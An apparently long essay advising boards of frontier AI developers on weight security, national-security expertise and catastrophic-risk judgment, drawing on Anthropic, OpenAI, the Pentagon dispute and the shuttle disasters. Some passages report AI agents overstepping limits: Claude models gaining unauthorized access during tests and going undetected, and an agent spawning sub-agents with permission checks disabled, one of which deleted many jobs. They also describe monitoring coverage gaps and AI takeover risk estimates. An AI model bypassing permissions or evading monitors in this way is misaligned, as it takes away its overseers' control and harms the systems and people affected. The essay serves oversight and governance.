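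The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who stole the weights and published them would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely than such a theft, but a director should ask how it compared the two probabilities.

In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that every frontier developer have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once its models reach either of two higher capability thresholds, one of which is automated research. At the automated-research threshold, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, and controls that bind even the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful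 developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. At the automated-research threshold, it commits instead to pursuing the goals in its published roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold, at which it thinks developers should have roughly level 4 security. Its August report suggests that its own security falls short of that. Its directors may have good reasons to continue, but they should know that they are accepting this gap.

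The two scales are also easy to confuse. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 does not cover the insiders best placed to steal the weights. A director who hears that the company has "level 3 security" should ask which scale is being used.

On December 4 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security reviews had rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders can't see many of the relevant controls. The objection carries little weight on state attackers, because Anthropic's own account of that threat is similar.

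### Known incidents

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief would copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so a company with poor detection might not notice. The known incidents involved documents, access or outputs.

*The Zero-Day Monster* reports that in March 2026 a misconfigured content system at Anthropic exposed internal documents describing Claude Mythos before its launch. In April, the contractors gained access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took weights or customer data.

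Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, they collect a model's outputs in bulk and train their own model on them. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this to American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Anthropic described its own defenses against distillation as "not yet highly robust". It also acknowledges that as better defenses make legitimate access harder to abuse, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

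### Breaking the claim into parts

A director can replace the general claim with narrower ones that someone could check. The figures in the right-hand column are invented.

| What a board paper might claim | A version directors could test |
|---|---|
| "We tightly control access to the weights." | "Last month 31 employees, 6 people at our cloud provider and 4 automated services could have copied them." |
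| "We passed an outside security test." | "Five attackers had six weeks and an ordinary employee's laptop. They reached the training cluster but not the weights." |
| "We monitor our systems around the clock." | "We noticed the attackers on day 19." |
| "We are addressing the remaining issues." | "Two serious gaps are open. The chief executive accepted both until March 1." |

Directors should ask how many people and systems can copy the weights. The count should include contractors, cloud providers' staff and software, and anyone who can grant themselves access. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. It redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Directors should ask to see all the redacted caveats.

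**What did an outside attack achieve?** Companies hire "red teams" to attack them and report how far they got. A failed attack proves only that this team failed with the time, starting point and rules that management gave it. If management put the cloud provider or the staff's AI agents off limits, the board learns nothing about those routes. A few consultants working for two weeks are also a poor test of whether the company could stop an intelligence service. In 2024, Anthropic planned to have outside teams simulate insiders and compromised suppliers, and to plant fake model weights as bait. A director there could ask whether anyone has taken the bait in an exercise, and whether the alarm went off.

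**How long did detection take?** Management may instead report the response time, which usually looks better. Anthropic counted its 90-minute response time in April from when an outside tip alerted it to the problem, but the access route had already been open for several weeks. Detection was also slow when Claude models gained unauthorized access during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

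Detection time is most informative when directors compare it with the time a theft would take. One of Anthropic's ten controls limits how fast data can leave its network. If a set of weights takes up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying everything out would take two million seconds, or about 23 days. In the invented example, the company noticed the attackers on day 19, so it would have stopped them only a few days before they finished. At ten megabytes per second, the copying would take a little over two days, and the company would have noticed far too late. The limit also has to cover every route out of the network, including physical ones.

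**Which gaps are open, and who accepted them?** Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of July 1, 2027 for completing "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements. It also describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". If so, the improvements that miss the deadline may matter more than those completed on time. The board receives the unredacted roadmap, so directors can ask which items are likely to be late and who decided the company could go without them. Under the July policy, the board approves changes to the policy's text, so directors would have to decide whether to accept another exclusion like the one for insiders if management proposed it.

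### Where corporate experience helps

A director who has overseen cybersecurity at a bank would recognize much of this. The April incident was a fairly ordinary failure at a supplier. Patching, access reviews, separated networks and rehearsed incident response all matter at a frontier developer too. Such a director is probably quicker than a machine-learning researcher to notice that a response time was given instead of a detection time.

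Experience with recovering from attacks is less useful here. A bank can cancel stolen cards, restore its systems from backups and compensate customers, so it can reasonably accept some successful attacks. A frontier developer can't plan to recover from the theft of a dangerous model's weights, so it has to spend much more on prevention. Many companies also leave defence against determined state attackers to others, which a developer of potentially dangerous models can't do.

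Restricting access is also harder for AI companies. A bank can keep most employees away from its most sensitive systems without slowing them down much, but AI researchers run experiments on the company's most valuable models all day. Giving them tools to work without direct access to the weights helps. Completely isolating systems from outside networks would help more, but it would reduce productivity. In May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to isolate some systems that run models soon. Directors should ask for that measurement, because otherwise management is weighing a visible loss of productivity against a risk that nobody has quantified.

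The least familiar problem is the company's own AI agents, which work inside its systems, often with an employee's permissions. Anthropic now counts them as potential insiders. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search those records for suspicious behavior by people or models.

The company's monitoring was still incomplete in August. The more thorough of its two internal monitors checked 25% of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other traffic in which models used tools. If the monitor selected calls from that other traffic at random, it would have had about an 18% chance of checking at least one call in an episode of 100.

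In one case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions, and might not have noticed if one of them had copied a file instead. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this bypass of permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such clusters.

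## What does national-security experience add?

A security engineer can estimate what it would take to stop each kind of attacker on RAND's five-level scale. But to decide which kind to prepare for, the company has to judge how badly a foreign government wants the weights, and whether that government could get most of the benefit more easily by copying the model's outputs. People usually learn to make such judgments by working in government.

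National-security experience means practical knowledge of how states, militaries and intelligence services decide and act. It overlaps with information-security experience, and some people have both. But a bank's security chief may never have dealt with the Pentagon, and a former diplomat may not know how a company restricts access to its servers. As directors, the two would ask different questions about the same event.

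| Event | Information-security question | National-security question |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reach a system that holds weights | How far did they get, and how long were they inside? | Which state sent them, and what would it do with the model? |
| A model explains part of a weapon's design | Who can open the transcript? | Is the explanation right, and who has the clearance to tell us? |
| The military wants fewer limits on a model | Could we change or disable the copy on its networks? | What do officials consider lawful, and what will they do if we refuse? |

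### Findings that most directors can't see

Suppose a model describes how to get past a difficult step in making a nuclear weapon. Staff without security clearances can compare the answer with published research, but that won't help much if the real solution is secret. They may dismiss a correct answer, or take seriously one that a weapons scientist would know won't work. The company therefore needs government specialists to read the transcript, who may be able to give only a short verdict in return.

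An experienced director can still question the verdict by asking whether the specialists saw the model's best attempts or only a few samples. The director can also ask whether "not concerning" means that the model was wrong or that hostile states already know what it wrote. The second answer would be much less reassuring, because a terrorist group might not already have that knowledge.

A director who once held a clearance may still not get access to secrets, since officials normally show them only to people who need them for current work. A director who does get access can't repeat the details to colleagues without clearances, who then have to vote on that director's word. The board would do better to ask the agency for an unclassified summary that every director can read. If the agency refuses, the minutes should at least record that the board relied on a private assurance.

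### Paul Nakasone at OpenAI

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Until earlier that year he ran both U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. OpenAI (2024) called him a leading expert in cybersecurity and stressed the field's growing importance. ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board* reported that he would help protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors".

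The stated case for Nakasone was therefore mostly about information security. He has also run organizations that break into other countries' networks, which is a less common qualification, and he presumably knows how a state chooses its targets. OpenAI also said it would consult two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Advisers can give a board some of this knowledge, but they can't vote on its decisions.

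Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded to Nakasone's appointment by writing "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). The obvious fear is surveillance, because ChatGPT's users tell it a lot about themselves and Nakasone used to run the NSA, which collects private communications. Snowden wrote this the day after the announcement, so he was judging OpenAI's motives rather than Nakasone's work as a director.

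Little is public about what Nakasone has done since. Three months after he joined, the committee gained the power to delay releases, but its discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether he pushed for that power or has ever opposed management.

### Richard Fontaine at Anthropic

Richard Fontaine is a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not a director. The trust has up to five members, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. It can elect a majority of the board, and it advises the company's leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for going public, lists national security as one of four fields in which trustees should have expertise.

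Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He has worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. In Anthropic's announcement, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said that Fontaine would help guide the company through AI's effects on global security. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that democracies had to keep their lead in responsible AI development, and that the Trust would help with decisions affecting "the global balance of power". Anthropic evidently wanted advice on geopolitics, a broader job than the one OpenAI described for Nakasone.

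Fontaine's appointment came in June 2025, a day after Anthropic announced models for American national-security customers (Wiggers, 2025, *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust*). Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) treats his role as a sign that the company and the security establishment are merging. It adds that he is an executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private group of officials, executives and academics. This evidence concerns Fontaine's affiliations rather than his decisions as a trustee, but the timing gives the criticism some force because Anthropic was seeking security agencies as customers when it gained a trustee with a national-security background.

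Fontaine's contribution is as hard to see as Nakasone's. Anthropic consults the trustees on changes to its safety framework and sends them its capability and safeguards reports before a release, so he has had the chance to comment on both. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the agreement governing the Trust isn't public. The Trust can also block important company decisions under terms that Anthropic hasn't disclosed, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report.

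In October 2026 the Trust gained a second member with defense ties, the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. He belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government on defense and technology, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Stubbs can probably judge a finding about weapons better than a former policy official could, while Fontaine is probably the better judge of how a government will react to it.

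### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic had to make that kind of judgment in February 2026. Claude had been the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept that language.

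Amodei refused on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", as quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic.

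A director with an ordinary business background may think "any lawful use" is a modest request. Someone who had worked in intelligence would know that government lawyers and judges can decide in secret what is lawful. Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret court's reading of the law. Accepting the clause might have committed Anthropic to legal interpretations it would never see. A former official could also have argued the other side, that elected governments should set these limits rather than suppliers. The board would have benefited from hearing both arguments from someone who knew how such decisions are made.

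National-security experience might also have helped Anthropic avoid an earlier mistake, if it was one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the Pentagon's reasons as a court later described them. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. A former commander could have warned the company that the military may interpret a supplier's question about one operation as a threat to future operations.

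It is less clear that experience would have helped directors predict the punishment. A former official who knew that the label was meant for foreign adversaries might have told the board that Hegseth wouldn't use it. Directors would have been safer asking management what would happen to the company if he did. Anthropic could afford to lose a defense contract, but the label also bars defense contractors from doing business with it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers delaying purchases or demanding extra protections. A senior Pentagon official confirmed that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic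 researcher*).

### Who made the decision?

Public accounts of the refusal are almost entirely about Amodei. He met Hegseth and announced the decision. He also negotiated with Michael by email. A court released the messages, and Constantin described them in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026). These accounts don't show whether the board voted or whether Fontaine and the other trustees gave advice. Kahn writes that trustees advise on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society, and few decisions fit that description better than the refusal.

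Amodei may not have needed a board vote to defend limits that were already in the company's contracts. But defending them risked a confrontation with the government, which seems like a matter for the whole board. Two days was very little time for directors to learn what "lawful" might cover. Hegseth's January order gave them several weeks' notice, if management told them about it. They could have used that time to decide which uses the company would refuse and how much it was willing to lose.

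The legal position is unsettled. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, and she set aside one designation (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also accepted that the company could restrict what Claude does simply by training each new version.

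That reasoning could apply to any developer that sells to the Pentagon and trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

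Other government demands are harder to refuse. In June 2026, officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). A company can refuse a contract term and accept the consequences, but it can't lawfully ignore a valid export-control order. A director who has worked in government should know which kind of demand the company faces, who has the authority to change it, and whether officials would accept something narrower.

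### Loyalty, secrecy and the race with rivals

Former officials may still see problems as their old agency would. Defenders of appointing them can point to the 17 former senior officials who filed a brief backing Anthropic's request for a rehearing. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they called the Pentagon's stated reasons a pretext and complained that it had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance. The group was bipartisan, but its best-known members, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, all served Democratic presidents. Their brief shows that former officials will oppose an administration, which is easier than opposing an agency full of old colleagues.

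A trustee who hopes for an executive job at the company can also have divided loyalties, because they have a reason to avoid annoying management. In August 2026 the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's Trust to become the company's chief global affairs officer. For former officials, a board can reduce the problem by asking whether they still have roles at any government agencies and having them sit out decisions that involve those agencies.

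People who have spent a career with classified information may also accept "we can't discuss that" too readily. Defenders reply that some secrets are necessary and that a former official is better at spotting unnecessary ones. That is plausible, but intelligence agencies have inspectors general and congressional committees to check what the public can't see. A frontier developer has few equivalents outside its board, so a director who is comfortable with secrecy can do more damage there than at an intelligence agency.

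The tendency to see safety as a race may matter most, because it directly affects release decisions. Directors who believe a hostile state will soon catch up will see almost any delay as dangerous. Amodei's reasons for welcoming Fontaine tended toward this view. Defenders can fairly answer that the rivals are real, and that American agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying frontier models. But a director with the right background is also best able to test such claims. If management says a two-month delay is too risky, that director can ask which rival would overtake the company in that time, what the evidence is, and whether the rival would simply copy the new model once it was released.

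Finally, this knowledge goes out of date. Nakasone left government in early 2024, about two years before the Pentagon's ultimatum. Understanding how agencies work probably stays useful longer than knowing about particular operations, and he has stayed involved in the field by founding a national-defense institute at Vanderbilt University. But few people with older experience would have expected the Pentagon to use its label against an American company as it did. A board that relies on a former official should also hear from someone who has worked with the current administration.

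## How should directors judge unlikely catastrophes?

A former general can tell a board how a hostile state might use a stolen model, and a security engineer can explain how a thief might steal one, but the directors still have to decide how much risk is too much. Most of them developed their judgment in business, where feedback comes often. An executive who sets a bad price sees sales fall within weeks, and one who has approved a dozen acquisitions knows how some of them turned out. There hasn't been an AI catastrophe, so no director has had that kind of feedback on their judgment about one.

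The feedback directors get can mislead them. If a release carries a 1% chance of disaster, a careless approval will nearly always turn out as well as a careful one and will get the product to customers sooner. A director who learns from results may therefore learn to be careless. People in business also learn to accept losses. A company can survive a failed product, and its shareholders usually own other stocks, so a board can sensibly make many bets that might lose money. That habit is dangerous when the harm is permanent and falls mostly on people outside the company.

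### The shuttle's two failure rates

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from NASA's management. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

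The engineers also disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

One NASA safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature rockets might fail 1 time in 50, and very carefully built ones slightly less than 1 time in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. Executives at a frontier developer make the same mistake if they cite the company's high standards as evidence that the risk is low.

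Management could also point to 24 shuttle flights without a disaster. But if the true risk was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so the record gave little reason to prefer management's estimate to the engineers'. By the 3/n rule for trials with no failures, it couldn't even rule out a risk of 12% per flight. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The safe flights had included warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers hadn't expected any erosion, so it was a sign that nobody fully understood the rings. A frontier developer that catches an agent leaving its test environment can make the same mistake by reporting only that it caught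 the agent.

### Safeguards that fail together

Management may arrive at a tiny risk by multiplying. Suppose a terrorist who wants a model's help with a pathogen has to get past three safeguards: the model's training to refuse, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and a monitor that flags suspicious accounts. Each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, so that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all three fail is:

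1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

Now suppose that 1 time in 1,000 the safeguards share a flaw that defeats all three. Perhaps the company developed them with the same examples, none of them in the obscure language that the attacker uses. The total becomes:

1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1,001 in a million

The chance that all three safeguards fail together is therefore about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, even though the flaw is ten times rarer than the failure of any one safeguard. Removing the flaw would make the system about a thousand times safer, whereas a fourth safeguard with the same flaw would barely reduce the risk.

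The shuttle's computers illustrate both kinds of protection. Four identical computers ran the same program, so if one broke, the others could outvote it. But a mistake in the program could have affected all four, so the shuttle also carried a fifth, independent computer that could control the descent.

Directors can test a claim that safeguards are independent by asking how many of the attacks that beat the first safeguard also beat the second. If the two are independent, about 1 in 100 should. If 30 in 100 do, and half of those also beat the third safeguard, the risk of an attack beating all three is 1,500 in a million. Attackers may also find a route that avoids several safeguards at once, as Anthropic's contractors did in April 2026 when they reached a model without its biological-weapons filters.

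### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate is really the chance of disaster if the analysis behind it is sound. To get the overall chance, one has to add the case in which the analysis is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

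Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and in that case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. Then:

(1/1,000,000 × 99/100) + (1/1,000 × 1/100) ≈ 11 in a million

About 10 of the 11 in a million come from the chance that the analysis is flawed. If the analysts worked for another year and lowered their own figure to 1 in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. An independent review that halved the chance of a flaw would lower the total to about 6 in a million, so the board should probably pay for the review first.

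A 1% chance of error isn't too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical publishing in which between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected what one form of lithium would add to the yield. An American particle collider ran for five years on a safety argument with a gap that its experts hadn't noticed. When two researchers corrected the argument, they still found the risk to be minute, but nobody had good grounds to assume that beforehand.

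Very small probability estimates deserve the most suspicion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist told an Oxford conference that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a newer machine near Geneva, was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the estimate is far higher than that. A mistake could just as easily make an estimate of 30% too high as too low, but when an estimate is almost zero, correcting a mistake will nearly always raise it.

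Several separate arguments that a catastrophe is unlikely help more than a more precise estimate of its probability. The collider's physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to stay electrically neutral, and that if dangerous ones could form, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument still applies if the one before it is wrong. A frontier developer could similarly argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and that its safeguards would hold even if the model had it. But if both arguments depend on the same team's attempts to elicit the model's abilities, one mistake could undermine both.

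### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

These calculations depend on someone's estimates, and for AI the estimates differ enormously. Paul Christiano, a machine-learning researcher who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026, gave his in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these numbers a way of stating his subjective beliefs, "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates".

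In an interview published on November 16, Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said the risk of an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

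His view had evidently become gloomier, but it is hard to tell by how much. Proportionally, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) also reports a much higher three-year figure, but that figure is conditional on AI companies taking no proactive steps. The 15% was not, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Other researchers' estimates have similar complications. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes several of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

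Surveys usually produce lower figures. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare events, asked AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) and members of the public how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates, along with forecasts by four leading AI models. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' estimates if AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

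The institute's highlights from that survey don't include the superforecasters' estimates for this catastrophe, so the table uses those from its 2022 tournament.

| Who | What counts as a catastrophe | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control over AI | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
| Median AI expert, mid-2026 | AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
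| The same panel, assuming rapid progress | Same | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | Same | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Same | 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050, 2.13% by 2100 |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5%, with no date |

The last row comes from a survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some researchers gave very high figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, declined to take part. He thought many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

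Survey results depend at least as much on how catastrophe is defined as on who is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%. Executives who want to reassure a board can find a survey that suits their case, as can critics who want to alarm it.

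Different definitions explain part of the gap between Christiano's estimate and the panel's, since humans could lose control of AI without a tenth of them dying within five years. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain some of the rest, but even the experts told to assume rapid progress put the risk by 2030 at only 1%. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules in time. Christiano thinks AI companies' risk assessment and governance probably aren't mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. Directors are part of that governance, so they should have some evidence of their own about how mature it is.

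### Do experts forecast better than generalists?

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores them on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The two groups were almost equally accurate.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. This is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on the speed of AI progress. But all four results were surprisingly high, so anyone who was simply enthusiastic about AI would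 have scored well.

Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views about long-term catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. A board therefore can't tell from a good forecasting record whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. But the median forecast in the tournament was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so a board should collect several estimates rather than look for one authority.

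### Small chances of vast harm

More than eight billion people are alive, so an 11-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 90,000 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues argue that such a risk is at least as bad as certainly killing that many people, and worse for anyone risk-averse. No board would knowingly approve a product certain to kill 90,000 people. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before people should take a warning seriously.

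Critics answer with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with an enormous sum. You don't believe it, but if the sum is large enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. By the same logic, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any release. An executive could also insist on releasing a model immediately because it might save billions of lives.

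Ord and colleagues reply that a story of catastrophe needs a plausible mechanism. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.01% by 2030, implies about 80,000 expected deaths.

These replies seem enough to show that directors can't dismiss the risk as speculation, but not that any particular delay would reduce it. Holding back a model for three months does little good if nobody uses the time to fix anything, and it delays any help the model would have given people. A director who proposes a delay should be able to say how the company will use the time.

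Directors may not need to agree on a number either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two researchers discussed the chance that AI would rapidly overtake every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%, but they agreed that either number was high enough to need a serious plan. A board can save time by first asking what probability would change its decision. If the answer is 1%, directors need to settle whether the risk is 0.3% or 4%, but not whether it is 4% or 10%.

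### Stopping rules and written estimates

NASA weakened its engine safety rules as problems appeared. Originally, it certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had each lasted twice as long without failing. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. It also redefined failure as a completely broken blade rather than a crack, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the argument for flying with small cracks might be right, but he objected that NASA kept adjusting its criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that flights could leave on time.

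A board can protect itself by setting stopping rules before it knows which model they will affect. For example, the company might agree not to release any model that completes a certain pathogen task in more than 2 of 20 attempts until an outside reviewer has reported to the safety committee. The board should specify who can waive the rule, and any change should apply only to later models. When a company rewrites its safety framework while its models are approaching the thresholds, as OpenAI began to do in August 2026, directors should ask how the current model would fare under the old version.

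Fixed rules go out of date quickly in this field, and a badly chosen one can delay a harmless model. The board therefore needs a way to make exceptions, but each should require a vote and a written reason.

A stopping rule should also specify when work can resume. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months. He admits few people share this view. A board that rejects his view could still decide what level of security to require before the next major training run.

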